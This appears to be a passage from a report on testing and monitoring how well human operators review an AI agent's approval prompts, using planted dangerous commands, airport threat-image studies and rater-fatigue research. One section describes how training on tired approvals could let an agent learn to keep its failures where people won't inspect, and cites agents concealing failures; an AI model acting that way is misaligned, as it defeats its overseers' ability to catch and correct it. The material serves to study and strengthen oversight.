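Giving 15 engineers four planted commands each should not be counted as 60 independent trials, even if it saves money. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that people differ in how well they find rare targets. Suppose one engineer in ten approves everything and the other nine catch everything. A group of 15 then has a 21% chance of including nobody who approves everything, in which case the test will show no misses however many commands each person sees. The FDA similarly warns that sample-size formulas often assume, unrealistically, that everyone is equally likely to encounter a problem.

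The protocol would take about 200 hours of engineers' time to support a 5% limit and 1,000 hours to support a 1% limit, if one late, end-of-shift command per engineer counts towards the result. Langer and colleagues discuss empirical tests like this as a way to show that oversight complies with the EU AI Act. They warn that such tests need specialist staff, that the results may not apply in other settings, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests after changes to the system or staff.

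### Setting a pass mark or removing the decision

A company can set a pass mark based on how much harm it will accept. Suppose the agent proposes a dangerous permanent deletion 12 times a year, and the company will accept one permanent data loss in ten years. If the engineer is the only safeguard, they can miss at most one deletion in 120, or 0.8%. To show that engineers meet that limit, the company would have to test 358 of them without a single miss. If backups would restore the data nine times out of ten, the engineer could miss up to 8.3%, and testing 35 engineers without a miss would be enough. Improving the backups is probably cheaper than testing another 323 people.

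The pass mark should apply to the late command in the end-of-shift session, because averaging in results from rested engineers would hide the problem. The company also needs a limit on refusals of harmless commands, since an engineer who refuses everything would catch every dangerous one. Even if the design meets both requirements, the researchers should investigate each miss and fix any cause they can.

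If the required miss rate is far below what people achieve in similar work, the company should take the decision away from the operator without running a large test first. Radiologists, who look for cancer all day, missed 30% of the rare cancers planted in their work. A tired engineer with a deadline will probably miss more than 1% of dangerous commands. The company should also take the decision away if engineers handle the early commands well but keep missing the late ones after several redesigns. They evidently understand the prompt, so better wording is unlikely to help.

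The FDA accepts some errors that remain after testing. In one example, several people using a blood glucose meter skip the disinfectant wipe even though they have read the warning, explaining "that's just not how I do it". The risk is acceptable because further changes to the interface probably wouldn't help and the meter's benefits outweigh the danger of infection. An AI company will find it harder to argue that further changes wouldn't help, because it can usually limit the agent's permissions or delay the action.

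The company could keep the prompt as an extra chance to catch a mistake, but it shouldn't list it as an effective control in the risk analysis. The prompt also uses up attention that the engineer needs for other decisions. For permanent deletions, it would be simpler to block the agent from making them and have a rested engineer carry out the few necessary ones the next morning.

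## Monitoring operators' decisions after release

A test before release covers a few hours of work by people who know they are in a study. After release, the agent gets new models, customers give it new jobs, and operators form habits over months. A company that relies on its operators' decisions therefore has to keep checking them. The log already holds much of what the company needs, including what the operator decided, how long the decision took and how many other prompts were waiting.

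### Records that suggest review is failing

Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for review times that drop while approvals stay constant, review times that don't rise with the complexity of the work, shifts in how often operators disagree with the agent, and fewer requests for information when the stakes rise. A growing number of broad "always allow" rules is another warning sign. All of these can have innocent explanations, so the company needs a way to tell when they do.

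| Sign | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions get faster while the approval rate stays the same | Operators recognise familiar commands | See whether they also speed up on commands they have never seen |
| Hard commands take no longer than easy ones | The prompt explains hard commands well, or the company has misjudged which are hard | Have rested engineers judge the same prompts and compare times and answers |
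| Operators open the details less often | The prompt now shows what they need | Plant a command whose danger is visible only in the details |
| Operators create more broad "always allow" rules | They have moved the agent to an isolated machine | List what each rule permits on the systems the agent can reach |
| Refusals vary with the hour or the length of the queue | The agent does riskier work at certain times | Plant equally dangerous commands at random times |

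Decision time is the easiest of these to record, but it can mislead. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) analysed how three students labelled about 3,500 tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Over seven batches, agreement among the students fell from 92 to 60, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Their time per tweet also fell, from about 20 seconds in training to under 9. But the biggest gain in speed came early, while agreement was steady, and agreement fell most sharply after speed had levelled off, so an alarm based on decision time would have gone off too soon.

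Slow decisions are also hard to interpret. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked the mouse movements of people choosing between two AI responses. Raters tended to agree less on comparisons they spent longer reading, probably because hard comparisons take longer and also divide people. They tended to agree more when they re-read a response. For approval prompts, recording whether the operator looked again at the command's target may therefore be more useful than recording how long the decision took.

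A company can also ask a rested engineer to judge a sample of past prompts without seeing the original decisions. This works well for common mistakes. But if one prompt in a hundred is dangerous, a random sample of 200 will contain only about two, far too few to estimate how often operators catch them.

### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports solved this problem long ago with threat image projection, in which software adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' real bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a planted image. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it.

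Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to smuggle prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners whose detection rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, so the planted images measure at least some of their ability to detect real items.

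However, screeners detected a smaller share of smuggled items (79%) than of planted images. One reason may be that some planted images look artificial. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners considered about a third of them unrealistic. A company should likewise expect its operators to do worse on real dangers than on planted ones, and use the score on planted ones mainly to compare periods, teams or designs.

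It is less clear whether planted images improve detection. The airport's detection rate rose over the four years, but the screeners may have become familiar with the images, since the airport replaced as few as 10% of them a year. The study also had no comparison group that worked without planted images. Experiments such as the one with students searching for letters suggest that adding targets can help, but perhaps only when many are added.

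Planted images can also help interpret the other signs. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a four-month field study of screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes at a time instead of the usual 20. The longer they worked, the faster they got and the fewer bags they rejected, but their detection rate fell only when they had many images to inspect per minute. The increase in speed was therefore a warning sign only under a heavy load.

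Buser also found that long sessions mainly changed how readily screeners reported a threat, rather than how well they could distinguish threats from harmless objects. To tell which of these is changing when operators review approval prompts, a company has to record how often they refuse harmless commands as well as dangerous ones. If operators refuse fewer of both, they have become more inclined to approve, and cutting the number of harmless prompts may help. If they refuse fewer dangerous commands but as many harmless ones as before, they probably need better information about what the commands do.

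The results are useful only if someone examines them. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found in 2016 that airports were not sending their planted-image results to the national database as required. This limited the security agency's ability to improve training.

### The precision of 20 planted prompts a month

Suppose the engineer in the risk analysis really catches 50% of dangerous commands, and the company plants 20 a month. The standard error of the monthly score is:

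√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.11

About 95% of monthly scores will fall within 22 percentage points of the true rate, or roughly between 6 and 14 catches out of 20. If the engineer catches 13 one month and 8 the next, the drop could easily be chance. Even if the true rate fell from 50% to 30%, the second month's score would still match or exceed the first about one time in eight.

| Planted prompts | How the company might collect them | Margin of error at a true rate of 50% |
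|---|---|---|
| 20 | One engineer, one month | ±22 points |
| 100 | One engineer, five months | ±10 points |
| 240 | One engineer, one year | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | 50 engineers, one month | ±3 points |

Twenty results a month per operator are therefore too few to judge one person quickly but enough to monitor a large team. With 1,000 results a month, split evenly between the start and end of shifts, the company would usually detect a difference of nine points or more between the two.

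Planting more prompts would give faster answers, but more of the dangerous commands the engineer sees would be fake. At the airport, 2.9% of bags contained a planted image. The same share of the engineer's 6,000 monthly prompts would be 174, which would cut the margin of error to about 7 points. But the agent proposes only about 60 dangerous commands of its own each month, so about three out of four dangerous commands on the screen would be fake, compared with one in four if 20 prompts were planted.

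### Surveillance, gaming and extra work

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring operators is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data in performance evaluations. The company can reply that it needs the log for security anyway and that unmonitored review may give customers false confidence. These reasons justify measuring whether review works, but not ranking employees.

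The worry is realistic, because the EU requires extra training for airport screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, before scores have consequences for individuals. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people instead of chance. In the last six months they studied, reaching 0.9 would have taken 728 planted images per screener, more than any screener had seen. In the early periods, about 100 images were enough to reach 0.7, which is acceptable for comparing groups. These numbers depend on how much people differ and how hard the images are, so they won't transfer exactly to approval prompts, but 20 a month is clearly too few to justify a reprimand.

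A company should report results by team and show individual scores only to the operator concerned. It should delete those scores after a fixed period and promise in writing not to use them for pay or discipline. It should agree on these rules with staff before monitoring begins. The hard case is an operator who misses nearly everything for months. The company can't ignore that, but it can offer the operator different duties or remove the most dangerous decisions from the whole role without having to prove the person was careless.

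Another objection comes from Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people have a reason to improve it. Operators will wait before they click if the company sets a minimum decision time, and will open details without reading them if it rewards requests for detail. Planted commands are harder to game, but operators can learn what they look like or warn each other. The company can reduce gaming by setting no individual targets, replacing the planted commands often and basing new ones on real incidents. It should also plant only commands that its written rules clearly forbid, since a miss means little if experienced engineers disagree about the right answer.

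Twenty test prompts a month add a third of one percent to the work of an engineer who answers 6,000, but 5 percent if an automated check has cut the queue to 400. The company should reveal each test as soon as the engineer answers, so that nobody spends an hour investigating a fake attack. The real command must then appear for a separate decision. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once they know it contains no planted image, and an engineer could make the same mistake.

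### Approvals as evidence that the agent acted well

An operator's approvals provide almost no evidence that an agent is safe if the operator misses nearly all of its dangerous commands. Suppose 1% of commands are dangerous, and the operator catches 5% of those and never refuses a harmless one. An approved command still has about a 0.95% chance of being dangerous. If the operator caught half of the dangerous commands, the chance would fall to about 0.5%.

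The problem could get worse if the developer trains the agent on approvals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare pairs of outputs and a second model learns to predict which one they prefer. The developer then trains the AI system to produce outputs that this second model scores highly. Operators' clicks on "approve" could serve as a similar training signal.

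Training on tired operators' approvals could start the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues warn about, in which the training favours plans that are easy to skim, and these plans weaken the next review. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever approval is a poor measure of well-checked work. They add that a model that can predict what people won't inspect might learn to keep its failures in those places.

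Each step is plausible, and they cite research showing that people prefer agreeable AI systems and that agents sometimes conceal failures. But they cite no experiment that tests the whole loop. A developer could also break the loop by rewarding outcomes that software can verify, or by comparing approvals with an independent measure of how well people reviewed, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

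Tiredness may push ratings in a consistent direction, in which case its effects would not average out over thousands of ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) describe how this kind of bias might arise in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. Suppose rested raters prefer a careful summary to a slick one 60% of the time and tired raters only 40%. If tired raters supply 70% of the ratings, the careful summary wins 46% of comparisons (0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40%). Collecting more ratings in the same proportions only makes the developer more certain of the wrong answer. The paper focuses on raters under stress and presents the bias as a hypothesis, with no measurements of its own.

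### Evidence on tired raters

Evidence that raters are inconsistent is easier to find than evidence that tiredness is the reason. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a rater who scored the same exchange 47 once and 1 another time, although the AI system had only repeated the prompt. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. People's acceptance of AI output may also reflect their general attitude to AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who viewed AI favourably left more of its labelling errors uncorrected.

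The few results on fatigue are weak and mixed. Seven people rated AI-written stories for *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026). Three said they got tired. One of the three thought this would have changed their ratings, and the other two said "maybe". In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), people judged which of two texts a human had written, and their accuracy showed no clear change between the early, middle and late parts of a session.

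The decline in agreement that Abdulmumin and colleagues found looks more like fatigue, especially since two of the three students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. But the later batches coincided with university deadlines, and the time between the students' labels for the same tweet grew. Agreement was 98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, compared with 65 when they were more than a day apart. Such high agreement might mean that they sometimes conferred, although they were supposed to label independently. The students were also rating tweets rather than AI outputs.

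None of these studies compared the same people's ratings of AI outputs when rested and when tired, so the size and even the direction of any effect are unknown. Developers could measure it by showing raters some of the same items both early and late in a session. Most existing datasets can't be used for this because they lack repeated items and records of breaks and time on task. Until there is better evidence, a developer should not count a quick approval late in a long session as a success. It is more informative to check whether anyone later had to reverse the action or whether a rested reviewer agrees with it.

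### Three months of overseeing a learning assistant

Monitoring can also reveal whether the job itself discourages careful review. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. The project was action research, in which researchers study a real problem, try a change and observe what happens. The researchers attended weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

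The tutors found the workload manageable but the task repetitive. They didn't know whether their comments had any effect and weren't sure what standard to apply. One tutor noticed that they had criticised something in one conversation and its opposite in another.

In week 9, the researchers made six changes:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing which conversations to review | Valued; made the work more varied |
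| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Valued; created "a sense of community" |
| Comments on the tutors' own feedback | Helpful, but too infrequent |
| A revision of the assistant's instructions based on the tutors' feedback | Helpful, but happened only once |
| An option to save conversations for later | Little discussed; one tutor used it to bring cases to colleagues |
| Messages to students | Some use for correcting problems directly, but students could not reply |

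All but one of the tutors reported feeling more competent. But they still doubted that their work mattered, and Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can fix this unless feedback visibly changes the system. Someone in charge also has to set the standard for how the assistant should behave, since an interface can't provide it.

The study had no comparison group, the tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, and the researchers introduced all the changes together. They did not measure whether the tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes. Five conversations a week is also too few to show much about overload. The filter could weaken oversight, because people who choose the most interesting conversations may leave dull but harmful ones unread. Still, telling operators what happened to the problems they reported takes little effort and gives them a reason to keep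 reporting.

### Returning a finding to the risk analysis

In the hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a committee can restrict the AI tool to certain patients once a safety officer finds a pattern of errors. An AI company similarly needs someone with the authority to change the product, not just correct individual decisions.

Suppose the log shows that engineers approve prompts unusually quickly between ten and eleven each morning, and they also miss more planted commands in that hour. When someone asks why, they say they are in a daily meeting and answer prompts from their phones. The phone notification cuts off long commands before the part that names the target.

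Answering from a phone is deliberate, and it is predictable now that it has happened. A better interface could prevent the harm, so the company classifies the behaviour as foreseeable misuse that the design must cover. The risk analysis gets a new row:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Read the command's target |
| Possible use error | Approves a change to a live system from a phone notification that hides the target |
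| State that makes it likelier | In a meeting, with several prompts waiting |
| Hazardous situation and harm | The agent changes the wrong system; long outage |
| Critical? | Yes |
| Control | Phone notifications allow the engineer to refuse or postpone changes to live systems, but not to approve them |
| Check | Try to approve such a change from a phone; then compare the team's catch rate in that hour before and after the change |

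The company should also track how long the agent now waits for answers during the meeting. If the delays are long, engineers may start asking a colleague to approve everything for them, and that workaround would need its own row.
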